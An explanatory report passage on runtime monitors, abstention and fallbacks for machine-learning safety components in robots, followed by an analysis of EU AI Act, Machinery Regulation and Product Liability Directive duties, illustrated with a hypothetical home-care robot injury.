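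robot's movement while reacting: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

robot's movement while braking: 0.20 m

minimum separation: 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.94 m

Engineers then add margins for errors in the measured positions and for a person's arm reaching ahead of the body. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors, similarly bases their distance from the hazard on how fast a person approaches and how long the machine takes to stop.

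Until the detector responds, the two close on each other at 2.6 m/s, so every tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 m to the minimum distance. A detector that took an extra 0.2 seconds would raise the minimum to 1.46 m. Some current monitors are about that slow. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of camera images. That monitor is designed to notice dropped parts and failed grasps, and it is fast enough for that purpose.

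If the robot relies on the 0.94 m figure but detects the person 0.3 seconds late, the gap has already shrunk to 0.16 m. They will collide within 0.06 seconds, before the brakes begin to act, so the robot hits the person at full speed, as it would if it had never detected them. A test that records only whether the detector eventually detected the person would count this as a success.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the model

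Engineers do not have to prove that a learned component almost never fails if a simpler program, called a monitor, can overrule it. The monitor checks each movement the learned controller proposes against a rule that engineers can verify, such as the separation formula. If the movement breaks the rule, the monitor switches control to a backup that brakes the robot. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this arrangement, known as Simplex, in its review of robot safety methods.

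For example, suppose a safety-rated laser scanner measures a gap of 1.2 m. The monitor allows the robot to move at 1 m/s, because that speed requires a minimum separation of 0.94 m. If the learned controller commands 2 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 0.6 seconds and 0.7 m, the minimum separation rises to 2.02 m and the monitor blocks the command. The monitor does not need to identify what is in front of the robot, because the scanner measures the distance to any object.

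*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a more flexible version for controllers that learn by trial and error. A program repeatedly calculates the states the machine could soon reach and passes control to a safety controller if it finds an unsafe one.

The simple scanner also stops the robot for a pallet or an empty trolley. A learned detector could distinguish these from people and avoid the unnecessary stops, but if it can cancel the scanner's stop, safety again depends on the model. A reasonable compromise is to use the model to set a faster or slower speed at long range while the scanner always enforces the minimum distance, so that the model's mistakes cause delays but do not expose anyone to a moving arm.

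Where a simple sensor isn't enough, engineers can use two different detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examined cameras for driverless freight trains. It concluded that learned detectors without a second channel could not meet the failure rates required for safety integrity level 3, a demanding grade in a parallel system of standards. It proposes stopping the train if either of two channels reports an obstacle, and using image processing without AI in one channel so that the two make different mistakes.

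If two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000 independently, both miss one in a million. But if 5% of the obstacles that one channel misses are also missed by the other, for instance because of fog, both miss one in 20,000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that shared failures of sensors, models or timing can defeat several safeguards at once, so engineers need to test the safeguards together as well as separately.

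### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A monitor can also check whether a model is operating in conditions like those it was trained in. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that robots in real settings will inevitably meet situations where their learned behaviour becomes unreliable.

Dario and colleagues built a simple detector of unfamiliar images. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and overall variety of detail, and rejects the image if any of these measurements is at the extremes of the range found in the training images. If each of the four checks rejected 1% of familiar images, independently of the others, together they would reject about 4%.

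The detector rejected 19% of images of new runways, but the runway-finding software had been right on almost four-fifths of those, so an unusual image is not necessarily a difficult one. A model can also fail on an image that resembles its training data in every property the detector measures, which is more dangerous. Tesla's degradation detector has a similar task and can miss the conditions it is meant to detect.

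### Abstaining when the model is uncertain

Conformal prediction converts a model's confidence scores into a rule for when to abstain, with an error rate that engineers choose beforehand.

They start with labelled calibration cases that the model did not see in training. Each gets a score that is higher the worse the model did, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With 999 cases and an error target of 1%, the engineers rank the scores from lowest to highest and calculate which one to use as the threshold:

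position = (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990

Suppose the 990th score is 0.93. For each new image, the software keeps every answer with a score of 0.93 or less, meaning every answer the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives "person" 3% and "no person" 97%, only "no person" remains and the robot carries on. If the probabilities are 12% and 88%, both answers remain, so the software abstains and the robot slows down or stops.

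If a new case comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list. It has a 99% chance of being in the first 990, so the software keeps the correct answer at least 99% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the software will then abstain more often.

However, the 1% error rate is an average over all cases. If people appear in only 2% of cases, the software could wrongly rule out "person" in half of those and still meet its target. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating on 999 cases that all contain people.

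Even then, if people enter ten times an hour, a 1% error rate would mean one missed person every ten hours on average. A stricter target needs more data, because the lowest useful target with *n* calibration cases is 1/(*n* + 1), or 0.1% with 999 cases. Level d would require a rate of one in ten million in this example, so engineers would need about ten million independent cases.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee altogether. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on the day shift, and the factory then adds a night shift with dimmer light and dark winter clothing. If a fifth of entries now happen at night, and the software wrongly rules out "person" in 30% of those, its overall error rate is:

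0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

A new night-time case tends to score worse than the calibration cases, so it is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The calculation does not detect this, and the software's nominal error rate remains 1%. Engineers can recalibrate with night-time data, but only if they notice the change. Using successive video frames as calibration cases weakens the method in a similar way, because 999 frames of three people provide little more evidence than three cases.

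### A safe fallback

When a monitor rejects a movement or a model abstains, the robot needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down, stopping, moving back or calling for help. The right choice can depend on what the robot is holding. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that must stop while carrying a mug. Setting the mug down is a good fallback only if there is a suitable surface nearby and a clear path to it.

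The fallback must also work in time. *Towards Safe World Models* describes detection without a timely and available response as "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence". It recommends that developers report missed events, failed handovers to the fallback, how often the fallback was available and how much useful work the robot lost to unnecessary stops. Developers also need an accurate record of when each hazard began to measure lateness.

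### How well runtime monitors perform

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the conditions for which the software was intended, another was the detector of unfamiliar images, and the last looked for abnormal activity inside the model. The last column below follows from their results:

| Monitor | Errors it let through, as a share of all images | Correct results it rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
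|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Intended conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activity inside the model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the results for the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than for all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors in 12.0% of all images, not far above the monitors' 10.5%.

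The researchers counted a detection as wrong if its outline overlapped the runway by less than 70%, and they used simple monitors to illustrate their framework. More sophisticated monitors should perform better, but the researchers still conclude that current monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

Performance also depended heavily on the kind of disturbance. When the researchers added noise to the images, the detector of unfamiliar images caught every error by rejecting almost every image, even at the mildest setting. With a medium level of frosted blur, it missed 85% of the errors, a weakness that testing only on noise would not have revealed.

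Ajith and colleagues report more encouraging results for a monitor that uses cameras to check a robot's work. They trained it on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings and a few episodes in which people had labelled the stages and failures. In trials where the robot could recover from its mistakes, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures on a real packing task and 11 of 12 in simulation, without triggering any unnecessary recovery. The robot completed 35 of 40 real trials.

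With so few failures, the true detection rate on the real task could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%. In a separate test on recorded episodes, the monitor correctly identified the current stage of the work 93% of the time after training on 52 labelled episodes. It was much worse at recognising failures, with an average precision (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 46 out of 100. The score rose to 72 with 100 labelled episodes, which suggests that a shortage of recorded failures was part of the problem. Such a monitor can reduce spoiled work, but a safety function that missed three of 18 dangerous events would be unacceptable.

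### Safety cases and standards

No single test can establish that a learned component is safe, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For a packing robot, the main claim might be that it will not strike a person at a harmful speed. This could depend on three narrower claims: the scanner detects anyone within 1.5 m, the robot stops within 0.4 seconds, and the learned controller cannot override the stop. Engineers support each claim with calculations, tests or inspections and state their assumptions, for example that nobody climbs over the conveyor.

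Writing down the argument in a safety case lets a critic find a missing step. For example, they might notice that if the scanner works only at ankle height, someone could lean over its beam and put their head near the arm. But a company chooses the claims in its own safety case and can collect evidence for them without looking hard for evidence against them, so an independent reviewer is valuable.

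The safety case can also go out of date. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that the deployed system includes the model, its stored data, the monitor's thresholds and the controller, and that an update can change any of these. An improved model may produce scores on a different scale and make an old threshold useless, so engineers have to check that earlier repairs and fallbacks still work.

Standards differ in how much of this they require:

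| Document | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | A safety case that covers machine learning, foreseeable misuse and monitoring in service, but no particular failure rate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions in any industry | No binding requirements; it sorts uses of AI by how well existing safety methods can handle them and describes ways to supervise a model |
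| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the model, control of training and test data, analysis of its errors, a safety argument and monitoring in use |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installations | A risk assessment, safety functions of adequate performance, and protective measures where people and robots share a space |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Requirements for hazards such as falling, which existing robot standards do not adequately cover |

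These documents fill a gap in the general standard IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021) points out that the standard did not consider the particular features of AI. Even at the lowest safety level, the standard classed AI for correcting errors as "neither recommended nor not recommended".

ISO 10218 is the standard that applies most directly to factory robots. With its companion document ISO/TS 15066, it describes ways for people and robots to work together, including stopping the robot when someone enters its workspace, adjusting its speed to their distance, and limiting the force of any contact. But it does not explain how to calculate a failure rate for a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 covers models in more detail, and although it is written for cars, its methods could help a robot maker. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation will add legal requirements for some learned safety components.

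Humanoid robots have the least guidance. Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there was not yet a dedicated standard for industrial humanoids. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies and found that research lagged in using key safety standards.

### Robots with no safe state to stop in

Using a monitor with a fallback relies on stopping being safe. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually brake and cut its power safely, but a walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" because the usual standards treat a machine without power as safe, whereas a humanoid must keep its balance software running to stand still.

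The 0.94 m minimum separation distance can also be too short if the robot falls, because a robot 1.3 m tall can hit someone about 1.3 m away as it topples. Stopping in mid-step is especially difficult because the robot has only one foot on the ground and may need to take another step before it can stand still.

Ding and colleagues examined the problem using a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, covers the open side. When someone crosses it, a safety-rated controller wirelessly commands the robot to stand still, and a person must reset the system before work resumes. The robot also stands still if the connection fails.

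Conventional methods can give a failure rate for every step until the command leaves the controller, but not for the robot's response. The robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated, and nobody knows how often its balancing software will fail during a stop, so the researchers do not claim a performance level for the complete system. They consider the robot's laser-based obstacle stop a useful addition but leave it out of the safety argument.

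One option is to keep the robot in a state from which it can still stop safely. Ding and colleagues describe a method in which a neural network estimates whether a safe stop is still possible, and a backup controller intervenes before it becomes impossible. This could prevent many falls, but the estimate is a probability from another trained model, and someone would have to establish that model's error rate.

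Agility Robotics has tried a mechanical approach, in which its latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). A kneeling robot doesn't have as far to fall and may be stable enough to switch off. The robot still has to detect the person early enough, and its controls have to work while it kneels down.

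The objection does not rule out learned controllers for mobile robots, but it does mean that a stop command has limits. Until engineers can verify how a humanoid responds to a stop command, a factory can keep people far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them, or have it kneel before anyone approaches. Both measures make a robot that works beside people less convenient, and neither is easy to apply in a small kitchen.

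## European Union law on AI in products and on liability

European Union law deals with AI-enabled products in two stages. Before a product goes on sale, the AI Act of 2024 and older safety laws determine what its maker must do. If the product then hurts someone, liability law determines who pays and how much the injured person must prove. Breaking a safety rule makes a liability claim harder to defend against.

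In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main product duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

### How an AI system becomes high-risk

Most of the AI Act's product duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

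One way an AI system can count as high-risk is if it is a product regulated by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans usually qualifies this way, as a medical device.

The other route covers uses listed in an annex to the Act. These uses can seriously affect people's lives and include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, decisions on welfare benefits and face recognition at a distance. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list even though it cannot physically injure anyone.

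A listed system is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating traits such as their performance at work. Software that grades job applicants probably profiles them, so its vendor would be unlikely to avoid the duties by arguing that the grades only help a recruiter prepare to decide. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

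The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined safety components. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only add convenience or efficiency do not qualify. Software that plans a robot's route is therefore a safety component if a bad route could send the robot into someone, even if the software was designed only to save battery power.

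### When the duties start

| Rules | Date before the 2026 changes | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk by use, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Further requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
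| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |

The last change is a correction, which Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* also reports. The original wording left a one-day gap because the old liability law stops covering new products on 9 December.

A high-risk system already on the market when the legal requirements for it take effect does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same product sold later, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major improvements, though few vendors of machine-learning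 software will want to leave it unchanged for years.

### What providers must do before a sale

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reassess them as data from actual use become available. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible. It can use other safeguards for the remaining risks, and must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

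The provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing the system against them. The Act doesn't set the numbers. A provider that lets a detector miss one person in 100, instead of one in 1,000, needs a tenth as many trials to show that the detector meets the threshold. The threshold must suit the system's purpose and the remaining risk must be acceptable, so a regulator could reject the easier threshold, but only after someone examines the provider's choice.

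The law firm CMS summarises Article 10 as requiring training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers may use sensitive data, such as race or health, to find and correct bias when no other data will do, but they must delete it afterwards. European privacy law does not class age or sex as sensitive, so a vendor could already use them more easily than race or health to compare groups of applicants.

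Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. For a system like TruDi, that would include how accurately the model labels anatomy, but the instructions go to the deployer, not the patient. The provider must also, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain an output, so the article does not require an explanation for every output.

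Article 15 requires a system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose throughout its life. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. For example, hiring software might learn only from the careers of people it recommended, and so have no data on better applicants it had rejected.

### Human oversight under Article 14

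The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, according to *Article 14*. It can build in the means, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
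- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

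For remote face recognition, Article 14 also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article doesn't require them to check anything besides the face. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this two-person check where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Experiments show that people who know about automation bias can still miss a machine's errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of the bias, but does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch. A regulator could reasonably interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system as calling for this measurement. One way to do it would be to insert errors deliberately and count how many the supervisors catch.

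Critics also fear that compulsory oversight will move blame from the company to the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that oversight requirements can make flawed government algorithms seem legitimate and let officials and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

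The Act addresses part of this criticism. A provider cannot lawfully leave the supervisor to handle a danger that it could feasibly have designed out, and a deployer that gives the supervisor no authority breaches its own duty. After an accident, however, it is easier to show that a supervisor failed to press a button than that they had too little time or information to know they should. Companies would find it harder to shift blame if they had to publish the results of tests on supervisors as well as on the model.

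### Machinery and medical devices

Before the Omnibus, a maker of high-risk machinery had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, as the Act already did for cars and aircraft. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that AI inside a machine will come under the machinery rules instead.

The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk, data, information, oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, so a factory that uses a safety system based on machine learning will have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent supervisor with authority to intervene, although workplace safety law still applies.

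The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for machine learning from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess a safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour will evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Makers must also enable the machine to record data about its safety decisions, and they must keep this data for a year. The machine must log the versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.

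"Self-evolving" clearly describes a detector that keeps learning in the factory. The term fits less naturally when the maker trains the detector once and then freezes it, though a frozen detector can also miss a kneeling worker. A maker may avoid the independent assessment if it uses an ordinary laser scanner to stop the robot and a learned model only to plan efficient movements. This gives makers a commercial reason to choose that design, which is easier to verify.

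Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and their own legislation, with a combined assessment. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it can limit because medical or other product law already gives equal or better protection. That decision will partly determine how much the makers of AI devices have to do in 2028.

### Software as a defective product

Europe's 1985 liability law left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on a device or a remote server. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

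An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand can be liable even if another company built it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer. If a talking toy uses a defective model, both the toy company and the model's supplier could be liable.

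This avoids the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. However, the directive does not treat information as a product, so a defendant could still argue that a complaint concerns a chatbot's words rather than a defect in its software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that lets a product learn dangerous behaviour cannot defend itself merely by showing that the product was safe when sold.

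A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) warns small software businesses about both risks. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

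### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. With AI, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence about the defect and whether it caused the harm. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

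Courts must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

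A further presumption is aimed at opaque products. It applies if, despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity would make it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to establish that the difficulty is excessive.

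The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists access to evidence and the presumptions among the directive's new procedural mechanisms. They matter most when an injury has several plausible causes that only the company can test.

### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that the owner does not use for work. Covington (2025) notes that this includes medically recognised psychological harm and property damage of any amount. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used only for work, financial loss on its own, invasion of privacy and discrimination. A job applicant could not claim for a biased rejection alone, but might attempt a claim if it led to depression.

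That applicant would have to use equality law, which bans discrimination in hiring and can shift the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Such facts are hard to obtain. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to give any information.

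The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims. It would have applied to fault-based claims against deployers as well as makers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive could have covered discrimination where national law allowed compensation. But claimants would still have had to prove fault, or persuade a court to presume it after the defendant refused to disclose evidence.

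According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovative. The Product Liability Directive already covers injuries but not discrimination, which the comparison fits less well.

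Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes concern about AI agents that cause harm before their commercial release. The Product Liability Directive offers little help in such cases, because companies are not liable under it for products they have not put on the market or into service.

### Late national laws

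The revised Product Liability Directive takes effect through national legislation, which every member state must have in place by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of the 27 states had published draft bills. Austria consulted on its draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament, Januschewsky reports.

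People in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they may be unable to extend an old definition to cover software or to add a presumption. The state may owe compensation for its delay, but an injured person would have to claim it in a second lawsuit.

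### A home-care robot that injures its user

Suppose that in October 2028 a company starts selling a robot that carries meals and picks things up for older people. It has no medical purpose, so it counts as machinery. A detector trained with machine learning stops it when someone is in the way. One night in March 2029, the company updates the detector. The next morning the robot drives into its owner, Maria, while she is kneeling, and breaks her hip. The company says nobody can explain why the detector missed her.

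Before the first sale, the company had to consider that people might kneel or fall in front of the robot. If the detector counts as self-evolving, an independent body had to assess it, and the company had to tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. The new requirements for AI in machinery should also apply by then. According to CMS, they must reflect the AI Act's rule that providers report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. A quick report could prompt the company or the authorities to withdraw the update before it injured anyone else.

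Maria sues. Her simplest argument is that a robot driving into a person in an ordinary living room is an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, it must presume a defect. It must then also presume causation, because a broken bone is a typical result of a collision. She could also win a presumption of defect by showing that the company skipped a mandatory assessment meant to prevent such accidents.

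The company might reply that Maria fell against a robot that was already stopping. The court could then order the company to disclose the robot's recordings, its test results and both versions of the detector. Engineers could run that morning's recording through each version. If only the old one stops the robot in time, the update is very likely to blame, even if nobody can say what changed inside the model.

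Records from other homes could also help. Suppose the company's 10,000 robots had two collisions each month before the update and 12 in the month after, while people used them in the same way. About ten of the 12 would not have happened without the update, so the chance that Maria's was one of them is about 83%. If collisions had risen only from two to three, the chance would be about 33%, and she would need other evidence.

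The company cannot defend itself by saying that the decision cannot be explained. Saying so helps Maria argue that proof is excessively difficult. If the court agrees, she has to show only that a defect and its role in her injury are likely. The company could try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may exclude this defence. But an error that nobody can explain may still be easy to discover, and a few trials with kneeling people might have revealed this one.

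She should act quickly because the company may have to keep the detector's safety data for only one year, even though she has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. A court can presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but that may not help her if the company lawfully deleted the recording before she asked for it.

If a carer was in the room and failed to press the stop button, the company still owes Maria full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the carer's employer. This limits how far a manufacturer can shift the cost of its defect to a supervisor. If Maria was the only supervisor, the company might argue that she should have stopped the robot herself, since a court can reduce her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the harm. That argument would be weak because she was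 on her knees with her back to the robot.

If Maria had bought the robot in November 2026, the 1985 law would normally apply, which has no special presumption for complex products. The new directive would cover her only if the update changed the robot so substantially that it counted as a new product.

### The argument over delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act to give companies more time to prepare. The Omnibus gives similar reasons for its shorter delay: technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the necessary authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the machinery change as a way to avoid overlapping rules. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right politician who led Parliament's work on the law, argues that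 Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations objected to the Commission's wider package, which also proposed changes to privacy law, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Consumer groups had more success on liability. *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, from the European consumer federation BEUC, lists the new directive among the federation's achievements.

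The case for delay is strongest where a duty depends on a missing standard. A company cannot easily design a test of "appropriate" accuracy if regulators may later expect a different one, and it cannot obtain an assessment if no authorised body exists to carry it out. The case is weaker for duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping logs, giving a supervisor the authority to overrule software or telling job applicants that an employer is using such software. The Omnibus could have kept the original timetable for those duties of deployers.

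The delay also affects products differently. Until August 2028, medical law still requires risky devices to be assessed, and injured patients will be able to claim compensation under the new directive in countries that have adopted it into national law. Hiring software has no comparable safety regime, and the directive does not cover discrimination. For 16 more months, job applicants will depend mainly on equality and privacy law, usually without the test results that would show whether they have a case.
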